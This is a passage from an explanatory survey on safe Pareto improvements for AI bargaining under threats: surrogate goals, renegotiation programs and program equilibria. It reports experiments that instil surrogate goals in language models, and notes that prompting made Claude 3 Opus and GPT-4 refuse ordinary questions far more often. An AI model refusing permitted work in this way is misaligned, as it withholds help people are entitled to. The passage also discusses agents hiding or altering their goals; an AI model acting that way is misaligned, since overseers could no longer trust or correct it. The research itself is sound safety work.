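Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert with large oil reserves. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the territory. If both commissions send an army to claim it, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only a political leader, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war.

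| Who demands the desert? | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions use without armies | What the countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two games look identical to the commissions, so the commissions should make the same demands in both. The only difference for the countries is that a clash no longer causes a war. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one country could send an army against the other's unprotected leader.

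This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an action if some other action would be better whatever the other side does, and that deleting such actions doesn't affect how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine representatives who look up each game in a book with one page per structure, so changing the names of the actions makes no difference. Real negotiators might react to the names. Schelling showed that people often coordinate on an option because of its label, and a commission might take an army more seriously than a politician even if its instructions give them equal weight.

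In the button case, the surrogate goal changes only what happens when Alice punishes a refusal. She ends up with $9,500 with or without it, but Bob ends up with $10,000 instead of nothing. Nobody does worse, as long as Alice switches threats and Bob's program is as likely to pay as before.

A policy of refusal fails this test. Suppose Bob's original program would have paid. If Alice uses the selective threat program, switching to refusal saves Bob $1,000 at her expense. If she uses the unconditional one, the switch leaves both worse off on average. Alice therefore has a reason to resist refusal, for instance by committing before Bob does, but no such reason to resist a surrogate goal.

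Bob also doesn't have to estimate what a fair payment would be or whether Alice is likely to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists single combat as a historical precedent, because it settled a dispute without a full battle. The agenda also covers renegotiation programs, which look for a less harmful outcome after bargaining fails. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to outsiders who choose which game other people will play, such as someone who can give Alice and Bob $5 each instead of letting them play Chicken.

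### Why the program needs a different goal

Players can sometimes make a safe Pareto improvement without changing anyone's goals. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the players commit to what they will do for each combination of symbolic moves, then make those moves, for instance by writing them on paper. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. The drivers can make payments to each other, and one of them has an extra option that a sensible driver would normally never use. With the right commitments, every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, and no payoff is lower than before. If both drivers write "go straight", each now gets −2 on average. The drivers have the same reasons to choose each move as before, because the new payoffs are the old ones rescaled.

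This method can't help in the button case. It can change a player's payoffs only by multiplying them all by one positive number and adding another. Two of the outcomes, Bob paying and Alice making no threat, are already efficient, so any improvement has to leave both players' payoffs there unchanged. But if multiplying and adding leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, including Bob's $0 when Alice presses the button. A surrogate goal avoids this restriction because Bob's program assigns value to something Bob doesn't care about.

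Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around the restriction another way, by letting the players sell an outsider a contract that pays out according to their symbolic moves, much like insurance. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game where the players' total payoff can vary. Alice and Bob would need to find someone willing to bet on whether Bob will give in to extortion.

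### Getting the threatener to switch

Alice can ignore the surrogate goal and keep threatening to press the button. If both threats work equally well and have the same downside for her, she has no reason to prefer either, so Bob has to make the harmless threat slightly more attractive.

Bob's program could make the harmless threat cheaper for Alice to carry out than the original one. For example, it could treat her burning $490 as equivalent to pressing the button, which would save her $10 whenever she punished a refusal. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes this as choosing a cost ratio between the two threats. It calls the result an approximate safe Pareto improvement because cheaper punishments may lead Alice to demand a little more.

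Another way to get the threatener to switch is to make the original threat less effective. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest committing the agent to give in to it less often. Suppose Bob's program pays 50% of the time if Alice threatens to burn money, but only 45% of the time if she threatens to press the button. She makes $55 more per threat, on average, by threatening to burn money. If she fails to notice the surrogate goal and threatens to press the button anyway, Bob loses $1,550 on average instead of $1,500.

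Alice must also believe that Bob's program has the surrogate goal. Suppose the program pays half the time, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that it would ignore a threat to burn money. She then estimates a 45% chance of getting paid if she makes that threat. If she punishes refusals with probability p = 0.2, she expects $450 from threatening to press the button and $395 from threatening to burn $500. Even if the harmless threat cost her nothing to carry out, she would expect only $450 from it, so lowering its cost could not make her prefer it. If she always punished refusals, she would switch if the harmless punishment cost less than about $364. Alice is therefore harder to redirect when she punishes only some refusals, because she saves less by switching.

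Bob could offset her doubts by paying more often. If his program paid 55.6% of the time when she threatened to burn money, her estimated chance of getting paid would be back to 50%. He would lose an average of $556, which is still much less than $1,500.

A surrogate goal is easier to verify in open code than in a person, whose goals observers usually infer from behavior. An agent that often takes precautions against death clearly wants to live, but an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal spends nothing on it in everyday life, so observers get no evidence that the goal is real. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, considers this one of the two main obstacles to surrogate goals. The agent could waste some money to prove that it has the goal, or its designer could let others inspect it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements for players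 whose commitments others can verify only afterwards.

Once an agent has a surrogate goal, it would prefer to keep the goal secret, because anyone who learns of it can threaten it. The agent might also want to delete the goal, or protect it by adopting another surrogate goal. Yudkowsky had considered a similar idea and rejected it for this reason. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again. An agent that follows updateless decision theory doesn't need to change its goals in the first place, since it can adopt the policy of treating the harmless threat as if it were serious. This is less of a problem for Bob, because he submits a fixed program and Alice reads it.

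### What each threat costs

Bob may not know what the two threats cost Alice. For example, pressing the button might give her a reputation for ruthlessness worth $100 to her, which would reduce its real cost to $400. She would then prefer it to burning $490. Baumann identifies this kind of private information as the other main obstacle. He later modeled it quantitatively in *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019), including how a threat affects the threatener's reputation and how third parties react.

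Bob can allow for his uncertainty by setting the harmless punishment at, say, $350. But this also makes threats cheaper for people whose buttons cost them $500 to press. If they always punish refusals, they can now profit when up to 74.1% of targets refuse, compared with 66.7% before. Bob has to weigh a better chance of redirecting threats against the risk of attracting more of them.

If the harmless threat is too expensive, a threatener who expects to lose money from a surrogate goal may punish people for adopting one, and would have to do that by harming something they already care about. Baumann therefore recommends keeping threats about as profitable as they were before. This is hard if costs change over time, as they would if new mining technology made platinum spheres cheap. He suggests choosing a surrogate goal that gets more or less expensive to threaten as the original goal does.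 Burning money does this quite well if the original threat is to spend money on harming someone.

Alice might also threaten to do both things at once, especially if she wants the largest possible threat. Baumann's solution is a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one that treats larger platinum spheres as worse. A threatener who wants to make a larger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original goal. If an agent that feared for its life adopted the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat would target both goals.

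Choosing a surrogate goal is harder when a threat has more than one potential victim. Suppose pressing the button would also destroy Carol's money. If Bob's program objects to burning dollars and Carol's objects to burning euros, Alice can put pressure on both of them at once only by threatening to press the button. Bob and Carol would do better to choose the same surrogate goal, but then each might receive threats meant for the other. Baumann doesn't know how a large group of agents would coordinate on a shared goal.

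Baumann also considers surrogate goals that would benefit the target if thwarted. Instead of threatening to burn $500, Alice could threaten to give it to Bob's favorite charity, or even to Bob. This would cost her the same, so in principle the threat should work just as well. He calls this version particularly brittle, because Bob's program would have to treat receiving $500 from Alice as bad when it is part of a threat but good when it is a gift.

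### Bob's incentive to refuse more

Once Alice has switched, Bob would like his program to stop paying. If it originally paid half the time, continuing to do so costs him $500 on average and doesn't protect him from any harm. But if Alice expects him to submit a tougher program because of the surrogate goal, she will go back to the button.

Line 3 of Bob's program is only a partial answer. It applies the same rule to both threats, so Bob can't refuse the harmless one more often without also refusing the dangerous one more often. But this restrains him only if he thinks Alice might still use the button. Also, although Alice can read the rule he submitted, she can't tell from the code which rule he would have submitted if surrogate goals didn't exist.

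The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda distinguishes two conditions Alice might want Bob to meet. Under participation independence, his policy must be the same as if she had chosen not to use the harmless threat. Under foreknowledge independence, it must be the same as if he had known beforehand that she wouldn't use it. Bob could meet the first condition but not the second by submitting a program that refuses both threats equally often, but more often than he would have dared if he had expected her to use the button. The agenda leaves open whether the second condition is necessary.

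One solution is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and leave all later decisions to an agent that has it. That agent wants to prevent Alice from burning money, so it has no special reason to refuse. If Bob decides how tough to be before handing over control, he makes that decision with nothing at stake. The order of decisions also matters for AI developers, because a surrogate goal might no longer work once an agent has made firm bargaining commitments.

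Oesterheld has raised a related objection, which the agenda calls the justification gap. Even if a surrogate goal improves on Bob's original program, it may not be the best program he could submit. He might do better with a completely different one, such as a refusal program, if Alice's program would respond by not threatening him.

### Keeping the goal out of other decisions

The surrogate goal should affect Bob's program only when somebody makes a threat. If the program tried to stop all money from burning, it might pay for fire protection at a bank or campaign against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. Baumann's sphere is so specific that an agent would almost never encounter one by chance. He also suggests a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. This is more elegant, but it requires the program to distinguish threats from trades and accidents, which is the same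 problem the refusal program has.

### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues carried out the first experiments on surrogate goals. They tried to make agents based on language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount. They tested four methods:

1. **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals, tells the model to adopt one, and gives examples of which statements count as threats to burn money.
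2. **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money with the kind of answers that models gave to the corresponding ordinary threats.
3. **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second prompt rewrites it as an ordinary threat. A third prompt, which never mentions surrogate goals, asks for a response.
4. **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, except that the model doing the rewriting has had extra training on examples.

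The three-step method uses separate prompts so that the model makes its decision without any indication that the original threat was harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must respond as it would have to an ordinary threat.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener might offer to waste money baking pineapple pizzas. A good method should make the agent take the threat to burn money seriously but not the threat to bake pizzas.

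Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, because an agent that refuses everything already treats all threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore pointless ones.

For each version of a scenario, they sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They then compared the rate at which it gave in to the threat to burn money with the rate at which it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. Their main measure was the squared difference between these two rates, averaged over the scenarios. They corrected this for random sampling error, so some of the estimates are slightly negative. A true value of 0.001 would correspond to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

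| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Typical change in decisions that involve burning money but no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points |

With the trained translator, the three-step method also beat simple prompting. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn by accident or be burned on purpose. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and did not make the models more likely to give in to pointless ones. Both had at most a very small effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, apparently because the model refused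 to answer more often. It did not affect GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often on a set of questions about opinions and personality. The researchers prefer the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects.

Fine-tuning worked better when the training examples came from the model itself than when they came from the more powerful GPT-4. It worked poorly when the examples contained only a final answer without reasoning. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

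All of these models are old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from about the same time or earlier. Newer models might follow a simple prompt more reliably, so the ranking of the methods could change.

Small errors could still matter in a case like Alice's. Suppose an agent gives in to the button threat 50% of the time but to the threat to burn money only 47% of the time. At p = 0.2, Alice would switch only if the harmless punishment cost her less than about $189, compared with $500 for the button. If she always punished refusals, she would switch at any cost below about $415. If the agent instead gave in more often to the threat to burn money, Alice would have more reason to switch, but Bob would pay more often.

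The experiments also did not test whether a threatener would switch. The researchers prompted or trained the agents, and no opponent inspected the agents' code. Alice could read the prompts and the instructions that connect the three steps, but she would have to run the language model many times to find out how reliably it follows them. A fine-tuned model would be even harder to check by reading, because its surrogate goal exists only as changes to the model's many numerical weights.

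In every scenario, the agent could only give in or refuse, and each harmless threat had an obvious counterpart. Real disputes are more complicated. A company facing negative advertisements could respond with positive ones, but it has no obvious equivalent if its rival is just burning money. An ordinary threat might also draw in a third company that has no reason to care about the harmless version. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

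## Programs that renegotiate instead of carrying out punishment

A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice changes her threat before she makes it. With a renegotiation program, she can keep her original threat and he can keep his original response. The two programs compute the outcome these would produce and, if it is bad for both players, switch to a better one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how to build such programs and when self-interested players would submit them.

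### The Scheduling Game

In their main example, two people leave it to AI assistants to choose a time for a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob: slot 1 | Bob: slot 2 | Bob: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice expects Bob to submit a program that yields to a stubborn opponent. This program chooses slot 1 if her code is "always choose slot 1", and otherwise it chooses slot 2. Her best reply is the stubborn program, which gets her 3. If Bob's program is instead "always choose slot 2", she gets nothing. Any other program would get her at most 1 against either of Bob's programs, so she should insist on slot 1 if she thinks Bob's program has more than a one-in-three chance of yielding.

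Bob can reason the same way about slot 2. If both players insist, they don't meet and both get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium. It isn't a program equilibrium, because each program is the best choice only given its owner's belief, and both beliefs are wrong.

### Adding a fallback to a default program

To renegotiate, each player takes the program they would otherwise have submitted and makes it the default inside a larger program:

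```
RENEGOTIATION PROGRAM
1. Read the other player's program.
2. If it is not a renegotiation program, run the default against it.
3. Otherwise, find the outcome that the two defaults would produce.
4. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome,
   play your part in the improvement.
5. Otherwise, act as the default would have acted.
```

Suppose both defaults are stubborn, and both programs propose slot 3 whenever the defaults would choose different slots. Line 3 shows that the defaults would choose different slots, so line 4 sends both assistants to slot 3, and each player gets 1 instead of 0. If Bob's default had been the yielding program, the defaults would have agreed on slot 1 and Alice would still have got 3. The programs don't simulate each other forever, because line 3 runs only the defaults against each other.

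Alice can see that the fallback is worth adding by considering each program Bob might submit. If his program proposes the same improvement as hers, she does at least as well as before. If it doesn't, her default takes over and she gets what she would have got without the fallback. The second case assumes that Bob's program treats her renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated her default, so it doesn't punish her for being willing to renegotiate.

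A program can break this assumption even if its author has no hostile intent. Bob's yielding program yields only if Alice's program is exactly "always choose slot 1". If Alice instead makes that code the default inside a renegotiation program, the texts no longer match, so Bob's program chooses slot 2 and she gets 0 instead of 3. To prevent this, Bob would have to rewrite his program to look for her default.

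### Why one proposal is not enough

The programs also have to propose the same improvement. Slot 1 and slot 2 are both better for both players than not meeting, but if Alice's program proposes slot 1 and Bob's proposes slot 2, line 5 applies and the players still don't meet. Their disagreement has moved from the game to the renegotiation. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noticed this difficulty and called it the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

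In DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The sets can include lotteries, such as a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each player on average.

For example, Alice could accept slot 1 and everything that is worse for both players than slot 1. If Bob accepts only slot 2 and everything that is worse for both players than slot 2, the best outcome they both accept is slot 3. If he also accepts slot 1, Alice gets slot 1, her favorite. Accepting many outcomes therefore protects her if Bob is stubborn, and she can still get her favorite slot if he isn't.

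The players must use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, but they have little reason to argue about which one, because a player who dislikes the rule can announce a smaller set. If both players announce the same single outcome, every rule picks it. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing a rule to choosing a programming language.

A fixed set can still lower Alice's payoff. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that against one program Bob might submit, her set would lead to a lottery worth 1.8 to her and 0.6 to him. If she had added slot 3 as a precaution, and Bob's set also contained it, the rule might pick slot 3 and leave her with 1. Her program therefore needs to read Bob's before selecting which outcomes to accept. It can then include slot 3 only when she would otherwise get nothing, and leave it out when she would do better without it.

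### The minimum guarantee

With conditional sets, the players can be sure of a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the worst payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome:

mᵢ = the smallest value of uᵢ(a) among all efficient outcomes a.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Alice's worst efficient outcome is slot 2 and Bob's is slot 1, and each gives that player a payoff of 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of minimum payoffs, (1, 1), the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin.

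The players reach it in three steps:

1. Alice's program works out the outcome that she and Bob would otherwise reach.
2. It adds to her set the outcomes that raise Bob to his minimum, but no further, and leave her with at least her own minimum. If either player already has more than the minimum, that player's payoff must not fall.
3. Bob's program does the same with the roles exchanged.

If the players' sets of outcomes would otherwise not overlap, Alice adds outcomes to hers in which Bob gets exactly 1 and she gets between 1 and 3, and Bob does the same with the roles reversed. Both sets then contain the outcome where each player gets 1.

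Alice stops at Bob's minimum because a more generous offer would give him a reason to bargain harder. If she also accepted the coin toss, a Bob who would have agreed to slot 1 could remove it from his set. They would then use the coin toss, which would raise his payoff from 1 to 2 and lower hers from 3 to 2. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the general idea that a safe fallback should be no better for the other side than giving in completely.

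Rabin had shown that players who can talk before a game get at least these minimums if they know each other's strategies. The new result, from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), allows them to be wrong about each other. The paper also compares this result with Yudkowsky's descending lists, which reach the same minimums if both players use them. Yudkowsky didn't prove that each player would choose to take part.

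The guarantee is most useful when conflict is much worse than surrender. If two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. But it still allows wasteful outcomes, such as slot 3 in the Scheduling Game, which gives each player only half of what they would get on average from the coin toss.

### Why the guarantee cannot be higher

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players may gain almost nothing by renegotiating again from the outcome they have just reached, even if every round has to make both players better off.

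Suppose the Scheduling Game has ten rounds. Alice believes that by the last round Bob will very probably accept a lottery worth 2.9 to her and 1.1 to him. Her best plan is to raise the maximum payoff she will allow him by 0.01 each round, from 1 to 1.1. If Bob believes the same about her, he does likewise. Both payoffs rise every round but end at about 1.1. Adding more rounds doesn't help, because players with such beliefs can make each concession smaller.

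The result means that no payoff above the minimum is guaranteed for every set of beliefs that the theory allows. With some beliefs, the players could still do better.

### The button case

Suppose first that $1,000 is the only payment Bob can make. The efficient outcomes are then Bob paying, Alice making no threat, and any lottery between the two. Across these outcomes, Bob's minimum is $9,000 and Alice's is $10,000.

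Suppose Alice's default is the unconditional threat program with certain punishment, and Bob's is the refusal program. Without renegotiation, she would end up with $9,500 and he would end up with nothing. To avoid this, each program lists outcomes it would accept instead. Alice's program lists those in which Bob has exactly $9,000 and she has at least $10,000. Bob's lists those in which she has exactly $10,000 and he has at least $9,000. The only outcome on both lists is that Alice leaves the button alone and Bob loses $1,000 that she doesn't receive, for example by burning it.

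Burning the $1,000 ensures that Bob loses money by refusing, without giving Alice the full amount she demanded. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar use for burning money. In some games, their method of symbolic moves yields a safe Pareto improvement only if players can commit to burning money.

With p = 0.2, how much Bob loses by refusing depends on when the programs renegotiate. If they renegotiate before the random draw, refusing still costs him $1,000. If they wait until the draw has gone against him, he burns the money only 20% of the time, so refusing costs him $200 on average and he has a strong reason to refuse.

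Now suppose that Bob could pay any sum up to $10,000. The outcome in which Alice has $20,000 and he has nothing is then efficient, so his minimum falls to zero, which is what he would have if she pressed the button. The guarantee therefore gives him no protection, even if she asks for only $1,000. In general, it protects only what Bob would have left after the largest payment he could make. The programs may reach a better outcome for him, but that isn't guaranteed.

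Renegotiation also doesn't help a target who pays. If Bob's default gives Alice $1,000, the outcome is already efficient, so renegotiation can't improve on it. Like a surrogate goal, renegotiation can stop Alice from carrying out a punishment but doesn't prevent extortion. Bob can adopt a surrogate goal by himself, whereas renegotiation works only if both programs contain it. But renegotiation doesn't change Bob's goals, so it can't distort his other decisions.

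### Would a threatener allow it?

Alice may not want Bob to have a fallback. If he can pay at most $1,000 and both programs guarantee the minimum before the draw, he loses $1,000 whether he pays or refuses, so her threat gives him no reason to pay.

The fallback saves Alice the cost of punishing Bob, but that saving is small. Suppose Bob's program originally pays half the time. At p = 0.2, Alice makes $450 on average from the threat. With the fallback, a refusal costs her nothing, so she makes the same amount if his program pays 45% of the time. She is therefore worse off with the fallback if it lowers his chance of paying by more than 5 percentage points, or by more than 25 points if punishment would otherwise be certain.

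Macé and colleagues assume that Alice wouldn't punish Bob for renegotiating. They argue that if Bob's default stays the same, she only hurts herself by rejecting an improvement. That is true once both programs are fixed. But by the same reasoning, she wouldn't press the button after a refusal, and her strategy is to commit to pressing it anyway. She could also write a program that always presses the button if a target with a fallback refuses to pay. If this stopped targets from adding fallbacks, she would never have to carry out this threat.

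Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the argument for the assumption also has a gap. The published program offers the minimum to any opponent that uses the right kind of renegotiation program, however aggressively that opponent bargains. In the Scheduling Game, Bob gets 1 by accepting slot 1. If he can also count on getting 1 when negotiations fail, he loses nothing by holding out for slot 2, and he gains if there is any chance that Alice will yield.

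*Update for readers*, a note later added to Macé and colleagues' essay, accepts this objection and sketches a repair. Alice's program would offer the minimum only if Bob's program didn't bargain harder because of the offer. Because the code is open, her program can check this by examining how his would respond to a version of hers without the fallback. DiGiovanni expects the repair to be straightforward but had not confirmed it formally. The original theorem still holds because it assumes that players don't expect punishment, but the justification for that assumption has a gap.

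Even with the repair, losing access to the fallback may be too weak a penalty to deter a threatener. At p = 0.2, it costs Alice only $100 on average per refusal, and she may be trying to protect a payment of $1,000. DiGiovanni also mentions that players may avoid reading each other's programs closely for fear of being manipulated. Alice might check only whether Bob's program renegotiates, and demand more if it does. A carefully worded condition in his code would then have no effect on her.

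The proof makes other demanding assumptions. Each player must know the other's payoffs and be certain that the code they see is the code that will run. They must also choose their programs independently, so Alice can't announce her program first to influence Bob's. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds without independence, but this needs more checking.

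### Simulated conflict

Countries or AI systems could also renegotiate by replacing a real war with a simulated one. They would bargain exactly as before, but if they failed to agree, they would accept the simulation's result. The simulation could be as simple as a lottery that gives each side the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won a real war.

Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger one would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each country 50. These are their average results:

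| | Stronger country | Weaker country |
|---|---|---|
| Real war | 20 | −20 |
| Simulated war | 70 | 30 |
| Weaker country gives up the territory | 100 | 0 |

Both countries do better in a simulated war than in a real one, but the simulation also changes what they can gain by refusing to settle. The weaker country would rather give up the whole territory than fight a real war, but if the war would only be simulated, it should reject any offer worth less than 30. So if the stronger country expects its rival to surrender, it will agree to the simulation only if the rival promises to bargain as though the war would be real.

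DiGiovanni builds this condition into an example about two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if refused. Each system's renegotiation program keeps the same demand whether or not the other side renegotiates. If both renegotiate and their demands clash, each still tries to take control, but with weapons less destructive than a doomsday device.

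The two sides also have to agree on how the simulation works. Macé and colleagues imagine one country that accepts only a lottery based on its chances of winning and another that accepts only equal odds, so they go to war. Even if both want to use the true odds, they need to know them, and countries sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win. In a related approach, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* assumes that players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, and lets them commit to actions based on that.

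Simulated conflict fits the button case poorly. A simulated war can decide who gets the territory, as a real one would, but pressing Alice's button doesn't award anything to either player. If the programs only simulated pressing it, both players would keep their $10,000 and Bob would lose nothing by refusing. To preserve Alice's bargaining position, the simulation would have to make Bob lose something real, such as the $1,000 he burns under the minimum guarantee, or something his program treats as a loss, as it would with a surrogate goal.

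## When both sides commit: which pairs of programs are stable

Surrogate goals and renegotiation both start from the programs that Alice and Bob would have submitted anyway, but neither determines whether Bob's program would have paid. That depends on what each player expects the other to submit. A pair of programs is stable, or a program equilibrium, if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. The button case has many stable pairs, and Bob pays in some of them and keeps all his money in others.

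### The folk theorem

A folk theorem identifies every payoff that a program equilibrium can produce. Economists took the name from a similar result about repeated games that was widely known in the field before anyone published it. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the other can force on them when they play their best response. The players can sustain an outcome in a program equilibrium if and only if it gives each of them at least their floor.

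The proof extends the code-matching program:

1. Choose an outcome that gives each player at least their floor.
2. Write a program that plays its part in this outcome if the other player has submitted the same program.
3. If the other player has submitted anything else, the program plays whatever holds that player to their floor.

A player who switches programs gets at most their floor, so switching never helps. Nobody accepts less than their floor, because a player can secure that much with a program that ignores the other's code. Alice and Bob have different roles, but they can submit the same text if it contains instructions for both roles.

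Tennenholtz proved a version of the theorem in which the players randomize separately. Kalai and colleagues extended it to outcomes that require a shared lottery. In one of their games, two players choose whether to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If they toss a coin to decide who fights, each gets 5 on average. If they randomize separately, the best they can do is each fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of only 3.125.

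In the extended version, each player submits a description of the lottery, a random number and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the two numbers determine the result in a jointly controlled lottery. Otherwise each player uses their fallback, chosen to hold the other to their floor. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) drops Tennenholtz's ban on loops and instead reduces the players' payoffs the longer their programs run.

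### Any payment can be stable

Bob's floor in the button case is $0, because Alice can press the button whatever he does. Her floor is $10,000, because he has no way to harm her. Any payment from $0 to $10,000 leaves both players at or above their floors, so the theorem applies to all of them. For a payment of x, the shared text could read:

```
AGREED PROGRAM
1. If the other player submitted this same text:
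   Bob pays x, and Alice leaves the button alone.
2. If not:
   Bob pays nothing, and Alice presses the button.
```

If Alice submits something else, Bob pays nothing and she has at most $10,000. If Bob submits something else, he ends up with nothing. So it is stable for Bob to pay the $1,000 she demands, and it would also be stable for him to pay nothing, the $4,750 given by the coco value, or everything he owns. If Alice's part of the program pressed the button with a probability of only 0.2, refusing would leave Bob with $8,000 on average, and payments of up to $2,000 would be stable. In general, the largest stable payment is p × h, the expected harm from refusing.

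Even pointless punishment can be stable. Suppose the agreed program makes Bob pay $1,000 and Alice still presses the button 20% of the time. On average, she ends up with $10,900 and he ends up with $7,200. Both would prefer to leave out the punishment, but whoever does so alone ends up at their floor.

The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players need a great deal of coordination to reach any one of them. They compare this to a real estate office with many contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but they usually do once they can talk.

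Talking helps Alice and Bob less, because it doesn't settle how much Bob should pay. A mismatch is also worse for them. A buyer and seller who sign different contracts only lose a sale, but if Alice submits the program for $1,000 and Bob submits the one for $0, the texts don't match and she presses the button. One extra space in Bob's copy would have the same effect. Cooper and colleagues call the theorem's equilibria very brittle for this reason, and study programs that respond only to how other programs behave.

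Kalai and colleagues also make commitment voluntary. Each player can choose not to use a device and instead play the original game, without revealing their action in advance. This option doesn't protect Bob, because Alice's program presses the button against anyone who has not submitted the agreed text.

### Two threat programs and three targets

The unconditional and selective threat programs don't require an agreed text, so they give a more realistic picture of what Alice might submit. Bob can respond with a program that always pays, one that never pays, or one that pays only unconditional threats. The last of these tests whether refusing would have kept him safe:

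```
PAY ONLY UNCONDITIONAL THREATS
1. Run Alice's program against a program that never pays.
2. If Alice's program makes its threat anyway, pay.
3. Otherwise, refuse.
```

The table shows how much each player gains or loses on average at p = 0.2, with Alice's result first.

| | Bob always pays | Bob never pays | Bob pays only unconditional threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional threat program | $1,000, −$1,000 (stable) | −$100, −$2,000 | $1,000, −$1,000 (stable) |
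| Selective threat program | $1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 (stable) | $0, $0 |

Three pairs are stable. In two of them, Alice submits the unconditional program and Bob pays. He can't do better than pay, and she has no reason to switch. In the third, Alice submits the selective program and Bob never pays. She can't gain by switching, because an unconditional threat would lose her $100 on average. In the other pairs, at least one player has a better option. For instance, if Bob pays only unconditional threats and Alice's program is selective, she can make $1,000 by switching to the unconditional one.

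The stable pair in which Bob never pays is fragile because another of his programs weakly dominates the one he uses there. The other program never does worse and sometimes does better. Kalai and colleagues give an example of weak dominance in a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer (who is always aggressive), hire a flexible lawyer (who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers), or represent themselves. Hiring the flexible lawyer weakly dominates both other choices, so both spouses have a good reason to do it and end up cooperating.

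The same reasoning gives Bob a reason to abandon "never pay" in the button case. Compared with never paying, paying only unconditional threats saves him $1,000 if Alice's program is unconditional and does equally well if it is selective. If Bob thinks there is even a 1% chance that Alice submitted the unconditional program, switching from "never pay" to paying only unconditional threats saves him $10 on average. Paying only unconditional threats also weakly dominates always paying.

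Alice can work this out too, so she submits the unconditional program and collects $1,000. If Bob might be either kind of refuser, the unconditional program is still her better choice as long as the chance that he would pay it is above one in 11. If punishment were certain, that chance would have to be above one in three, so randomizing lets Alice commit without reading Bob's code even when she is less sure that he would pay.

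Never paying is better for Bob only if it changes what Alice does. The selective program reads his code, but it treats his two refusing programs alike because both would refuse it. If Bob has to submit his program first, and Alice reads it before choosing hers, he should never pay, because she will then leave him alone, whereas she will make an unconditional threat if he pays only those. But if Alice has to submit hers first, she will choose the unconditional program and he will pay.

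### Sparing only those who refuse everyone

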